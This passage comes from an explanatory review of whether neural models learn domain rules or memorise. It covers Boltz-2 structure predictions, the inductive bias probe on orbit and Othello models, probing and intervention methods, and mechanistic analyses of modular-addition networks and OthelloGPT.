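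Some results agree with physics. The protein p38α has two pockets that can hold a compound called 4-FPP. On its own, 4-FPP was in the first pocket in 99.97% of Boltz-2's structures. When Hasyim added a drug that occupies the first pocket, Boltz-2 placed 4-FPP in the second pocket in 99.99% of structures. This change is physically correct because two molecules can't fill the same space, but Boltz-2's training data include similar complexes. Better evidence of generalisation comes from EF-Tu, a bacterial protein that opens and closes. Boltz-2 produced a half-open form that is absent from its training data. This form was stable in one physics-based energy calculation but not in a second.

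Other results point to memorisation. The small protein chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time in experiments, but in only 0.0025% of Boltz-2's structures. The protein EF-Tu is open in crystals where it is bound to the molecule GDP, yet Boltz-2 gave the open form a probability of 0.0009%. The energy calculation did not account for such a low probability.

Hasyim also examined three complexes from Runs N' Poses, measuring how similar each predicted pose was to the training data:

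| Complex | Main predicted pose | Similarity of that pose to training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8A3A | Correct | High, like the true pose |
| 8CJG | Correct, with 74% probability | Very low |
| 8C3U | Wrong by at least 20 Å | Several times higher than the true pose |

For 8A3A, a model would give the same answer whether it relied on memory or physics. Boltz-2 got 8CJG right without moving towards a training example, although 60% of the structures in the correct pose contained a mirror image of part of the ligand. In 8C3U, it favoured familiar poses over the true one. Both behaviours occur, but three complexes are too few to show how common each is.

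### How a model can learn part of a rule

These mixed results make sense if a model has learned some effects of a law but gives them too little weight relative to what is familiar. Suppose a model calculates the odds of binding exactly as the glucose simulations do, then multiplies them by 50 because the pocket is familiar. The simulations reported 0.00 for three methyl groups, for which the table assumes a true value of 0.01%.

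| Methyl groups | Probability bound from physics | After multiplying the odds by 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 81% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 6% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.5% |

This model responds to every methyl group in the right direction, but it moves the ligand out one group too late. It resembles the welfare networks that learned an age limit but set it 15 years too low. Real biases can be much larger. For chignolin, Boltz-2's odds of the folded form are about 33,000 times the experimental odds.

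A model may also apply a law to nearby atoms but not to the complex as a whole. When Masters and colleagues replaced the residues in CDK2's pocket with dissimilar ones, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 wrongly left ATP inside, but they stacked one of its rings against a newly introduced tryptophan, which is a favourable contact. Škrinjar and colleagues found a similar pattern with Boltz-1x, a variant of Boltz-1 that adds physics-inspired corrections while it generates a structure. It removed most overlapping atoms and mirror-image errors but placed ligands no more accurately than Boltz-1.

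A single drastic change can't show that a model has only partly learned a rule. In the glucose example, a tester who tested only with three methyl groups added would pass the model, and one who tested only with two would fail it. Adding the groups one at a time shows that the model does respond, but not until the third group, which is too late.

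## What do new tasks and a model's internals reveal about its rules?

The tests so far compare a model's usual output with what a rule requires. But some rules involve quantities the model never outputs. For example, a model that predicts a planet's next position doesn't output the gravitational force on the planet. To find out whether it has learned anything about force, researchers can briefly train it on a new task or look for force in its internals.

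### The inductive bias probe

Many functions fit a small set of training cases equally well. A learning algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of these functions over others. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) use this tendency to test foundation models, which developers train on large amounts of data and then adapt to other tasks. They reason that a model that has learned a domain's rules should follow those rules when it extrapolates from a few cases.

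The tester describes the domain as a set of states and writes φ(*x*) for the state that belongs to input *x*. In a board game, the input could be the list of moves so far and the state the arrangement of the pieces. The inductive bias probe then has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset *D* of inputs with the labels of their states.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on *D*, which means continuing its training on these cases.
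3. Record the copy's output *m*(*x*) for inputs outside *D*.
4. Repeat this with many datasets, and compare the outputs for pairs of inputs.

Two scores summarise the comparisons. R-IB measures whether the model respects states, by treating inputs in the same state alike. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, by treating inputs in different states differently:

R-IB = P[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) = φ(*x*′)],

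D-IB = 1 − P[*m*(*x*) = *m*(*x*′) | φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*x*′)].

One domain that Vafa and colleagues used is a line of numbered positions. A piece starts at position 1 and at each step moves right, moves left or stays. Four inputs are enough to work out both scores. "Right" and "right, stay" lead to position 2, while "right, right" and "right, right, stay" lead to position 3. The table shows the outputs of three invented models for these four inputs, in the order given here, under each possible labelling.

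| Labels of positions 2 and 3 | Model that uses the position | Model that uses the last move | Model that ignores the input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

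Each row allows two comparisons within a position and four between positions. For the model that uses the last move, the outputs match in 4 of the 8 comparisons within a position, so R-IB is 0.5, and in 12 of the 16 comparisons between positions, so D-IB is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. The model that ignores the input has a perfect R-IB, so the test needs both scores. Even the ideal model has a D-IB of 0.5, because two positions get the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

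### Planetary orbits

Their main experiment concerns Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the coordinates of the planets and their star at regular intervals and predicted the next coordinates. The table gives its mean squared error on new systems and that of two trivial methods.

| Steps ahead | Transformer | Repeating the last position | Average position in the orbit |
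| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.5 × 10⁻² |
| 100 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.0 × 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻¹ |

Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position follows from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, so these make up the state. For numerical outputs, the probe measures the distance between the model's outputs for two inputs and compares it with the corresponding distance for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer did badly, often giving similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones.

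Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force itself. They supplied the correct force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits, and the model predicted the force at the other points poorly. To find what law it was following instead, they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of systems and applied symbolic regression to its predictions. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. In this case, the formula could include addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. The resulting formula is a surrogate for the fine-tuned model, but it is an equation instead of a decision tree.

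They repeated the search on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies. In the formulas, *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them.

| Sample | Force is proportional to |
| --- | --- |
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) |
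| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^*m*₂)) |

When the researchers applied the same search to an oracle that predicted each force from the two most similar states in its training data, the search found Newton's law in all five samples. They conclude that the transformer has no single law of gravitation and extrapolates as if it constructed a new law for each sample.

The experiment is better evidence that the model missed Newton's law than that it uses several laws. All five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same test set, with predictions from the same fine-tuned model. A single erratic function could produce five different formulas, because the search results are unstable when no short formula fits well. Vafa and colleagues give the formulas without a score for how closely they match the model's predictions, and three of the five don't include distance, so the formulas may describe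 the model poorly.

The task also required information that the orbits don't contain. When a star is much heavier than its planet, the planet's path doesn't depend on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does. A model could apply Newton's laws perfectly and still be unable to work out that mass. Vafa and colleagues made the task easier by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose paths reveal the masses. Symbolic regression then gave a force proportional to *m*₁/e^*r*. This force correctly decreases with distance, but the formula is still wrong, so missing information can't fully explain the failure.

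### Othello and positions on a line

Vafa and colleagues applied the version of the probe with 0 and 1 labels to the line of positions and to Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a row of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The models learned only from lists of moves. After this pretraining, every model's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time in Othello and 100% of the time on a line with five positions, but the models scored much lower on the probe.

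| Pretrained model | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent network (RNN) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

One explanation is that the models group boards by which moves are legal next, since their original task requires only that information. Different boards can allow the same moves, so Vafa and colleagues tested this explanation by calculating D-IB separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves. The other four models showed the same pattern.

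A transformer fine-tuned on the same small datasets from random initial weights had an R-IB of 0.71 and a D-IB of 0.84, so pretraining on Othello hadn't improved either score. But pretraining helped greatly on other tasks that depend on the board. For example, it raised accuracy at judging which colour had more discs from 75.4% to 95.6%. A model can therefore learn a lot about the board and still do poorly on the probe.

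Vafa and colleagues report that scores on the probe correlate with accuracy on three such tasks, with coefficients between 0.46 and 0.97, but they omit the coefficients' signs. Their main text combines the two scores in the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). This ratio is highest for the recurrent network, which was the least accurate of the five pretrained models on all three tasks.

### Changing what the orbit model learns

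Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked why the orbit model had failed, and changed its training in three ways.

The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and learned a separate list of numbers, called an embedding, to represent each bin. Nothing told it that neighbouring bins were close together in space. Liu and colleagues tested whether it had worked this out by using a linear probe, a linear regression that tries to recover a quantity from a network's internal numbers. The probe recovered the coordinates with an *R*² of only 0.86, where 1 is perfect. In small experiments with *V* bins and *D* training tokens, they found that

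1 − *R*² ≈ 0.52 × *V*^1.33 / *D*^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to reach the same quality. Using the coordinates without binning them avoids the problem.

Without bins, however, small errors accumulated as the model predicted further ahead, and the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to handle imperfect inputs. With well-chosen settings, models using direct coordinates then predicted better than models using bins at every training-set size.

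Even so, the models learned Newton's law well only after a third change, which limited how many past positions they could use. For a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*) × Δ*t*²,

where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity. A model with only two past positions has to work out *a*. A model with 100 can instead fit an ellipse to the path and continue it, as Kepler did before Newton explained why orbits are ellipses. The table gives the approximate *R*² of linear probes for both kinds of quantity.

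| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models given more past positions also predicted more accurately. As with the welfare networks, a developer who chose by accuracy alone would pick the model that represents the domain's law less precisely.

These results don't show that the same changes would have worked on the original model. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so a planet's acceleration depended only on its position. In the original data, the star's mass varied by up to a factor of ten. A model can work out a planet's velocity from two positions, but it would need at least three to work out the star's mass. Liu and colleagues also measured what a linear probe could recover, whereas Vafa and colleagues measured how the model extrapolated after fine-tuning.

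In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested extrapolation after fine-tuning. They kept the bins but recorded each planet's position relative to its star, and added a training objective about how the model's internal representation of a planet changes over time. After fine-tuning the model on 25 force values per orbit, they compared the predicted direction of the force with the true one, which points towards the star whatever the masses. The average cosine of the angle between them rose from 0.337 to 0.544, where 1 is perfect. A constant error of 57 degrees would also give 0.544, so the improved model was still far from Newton's law. The result comes from a single pretraining run.

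In their experiments, more accurate predictions didn't always follow physical laws more closely. Giving the model the distances and relative motion between bodies cut its position error by about two thirds, but its predicted orbits conserved angular momentum less well. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proposes another training objective, in which a transformer also predicts its own next internal state, and reports that this gives more compact representations than ordinary training.

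### Is the rule absent, or does fine-tuning fail to reach it?

Fine-tuning changes a model, so a bad result may come from the change and not from what the model had learned before. Park (2026) studied this in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* with a transformer trained on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The model received only city codes and answers, but linear probes could recover a map of the world from its internals.

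Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. If all seven tasks use one map, learning where the new cities are for one task should help with the others. Fine-tuning on angles helped with all of them. Fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances, and adding distance questions to another task's questions made the results worse. After fine-tuning, a linear probe trained on the old cities placed the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large as those for the old ones. When Park included the new cities from the start of training, the probe located them as accurately as the others.

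The model therefore had a shared map, but some kinds of fine-tuning stored new information elsewhere. Similarly, the orbit model could have represented something close to Newton's law even if fine-tuning on force labels didn't use it. Park's model is small and artificial, so it shows only that such a failure is possible. A poor result on the inductive bias probe could mean either that the model lacks the rule or that fine-tuning didn't use it, while a good result is harder to explain if the model lacks the rule. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, and a rule that fine-tuning can't use is of little use to someone who plans to fine-tune the model, even if the rule is there.

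There is direct evidence that Othello models contain some of the missing information. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that linear probes were better at recovering squares that affect which moves are legal next than squares that don't. This fits the finding that models group boards by their legal moves. But the probes also recovered the irrelevant squares better than chance.

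Rofin and colleagues explain this by separating the influences on training. Predicting the next move improved the representation of relevant squares but had no clear effect on irrelevant ones. The representation of irrelevant squares improved because information about a square can help with later moves, and because the network uses the same weights at every point in the game, so what it learns for one move carries over to others.

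### Why decoding a quantity doesn't show that the model uses it

Linear probes decode, or recover, quantities from activations, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports that a linear probe on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves, classified squares as empty, the current player's or the opponent's with 99.4% accuracy. This shows that the activations encode the board state, but not that the network uses it to choose moves.

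The free-travel file from earlier shows the difference. Suppose a network has two internal units. One copies the applicant's age, and the other is 1 for people with a library card and 0 for everyone else. The network approves an applicant whenever the second unit is 1. A linear probe will decode age perfectly from the first unit, although the output doesn't depend on it. Even if that unit were deleted, a probe for "65 or over" would still be 100% accurate, because the people with cards in this file are exactly those aged 65 or over.

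To test use, researchers intervene on the activations:

1. They find the direction in the activations that represents the quantity, often with a linear probe.
2. They change the activations along that direction so that they represent a different value.
3. They let the network complete its calculation from there.
4. They check whether the output changes as the rule requires for the new value.

In the free-travel network, changing the first unit from 70 to 50 does not change the answer, but changing the second unit flips it. The network therefore uses the card, not age.

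Researchers have done this with OthelloGPT. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, recount that changing the activations along the directions found by linear probes changed the model's behaviour, so the model uses at least part of the decoded board. They also recount that the probes' error rates were above 20% when researchers labelled discs as black or white, but below 1% in the later layers when they labelled discs as the current player's or the opponent's. A probe may therefore fail to decode a quantity only because the tester's labels don't match how the network represents it.

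An intervention can also mislead, because changing one activation while leaving the others alone may create a combination that never occurs in normal use, much as SHAP may run a model on impossible cases. Researchers therefore need control interventions that shouldn't affect the output.

### Networks that add on a clock

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known case of researchers working out a network's whole method. The network was a small transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. Hours on a 12-hour clock add in the same way, so 10 + 3 = 1. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these, then learned to add the rest after about 10,000 passes through the data.

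The network represents each number as an angle on a circle. For a frequency *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. It computes the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*, then combines them with identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

For each frequency *w*, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. With a single frequency, the correct answer scores only slightly higher than the closest alternatives, so the network adds the scores from five frequencies, which reinforce each other only at the correct answer.

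Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervention as well as by decoding. When they removed the five frequencies, accuracy fell to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance. A formula with only those five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, then found that similar networks can add by a different method. Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The Clock method adds the angles, as above. The Pizza method averages the two points and works out the answer from where the midpoint lies. The scores for answer *c* are

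Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, both 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 make 8. The Clock method gives the correct answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza method gives it a score of 1 for 4 + 4 but 0 for 1 + 7. This is because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is also the midpoint of 2 and 8. Networks that use the Pizza method compensate by combining several circles.

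The two formulas can be tested against a network's scores because only the Pizza score for the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. In a network whose attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions) was fixed, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. A standard transformer fitted the Clock pattern. Accurate networks can therefore use different algorithms, which is a form of model multiplicity, so finding a method in one network doesn't establish that another uses it.

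The two methods differ in detail, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders.

A poorly chosen mathematical description can also hide a rule. Networks that multiply modulo a prime number seemed to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed them in terms suited to multiplication and found a simple method. The networks use discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. A number's discrete logarithm is the power to which a fixed base must be raised to give that number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5.

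### Extracting rules from parts of a transformer

Working out a whole network by hand is practical only if the network is small, so researchers have begun to extract rules from individual parts automatically. Singh and colleagues did this for OthelloGPT's neurons, the single units in its layers. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activation from the board, the latest move and the discs it flipped. They then turned the tree's paths to high activation into rules, such as "this square is empty, the next one on the diagonal is the opponent's, and the one after that is mine".

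In the sixth of the model's eight layers (layer 5, counting from zero), the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons' activations with the trees' predictions left the model's accuracy high, whereas removing the neurons reduced it sharply.

They also tested whether the rules describe what the neurons do for particular moves. For each square, they switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern that makes a move to that square legal, such as a diagonal. They compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with control positions where a different pattern did. The table gives results for the 48 squares outside the centre of the board.

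| Effect on the legal move | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The larger effect on the matching pattern is good evidence that the neurons help apply the rule. But in about two thirds of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the model must also use mechanisms other than the extracted rules to recognise legal moves, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge.

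Language is harder because nobody has a complete list of the relevant features. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, extracted rules from GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time, and looked for three kinds of rule about when a feature becomes active:

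- A skip-gram rule activates the feature when one word follows another at any distance, as when "speaks" after the name of a Canadian city favours "English".
- An absence rule suppresses the feature, as when "Montreal" before "speaks" counts against "English".
- A counting rule depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

About 100 skip-gram rules described most features well, but they fit worse in later layers. Absence rules were common even in the first layer. People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which are unlikely to show what suppresses it.

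Friedman and colleagues scored the rules on the 100 texts that activated each feature most strongly and 100 that didn't activate it at all. This test leaves out weak and moderate activations, so the rules may be less accurate on ordinary text.
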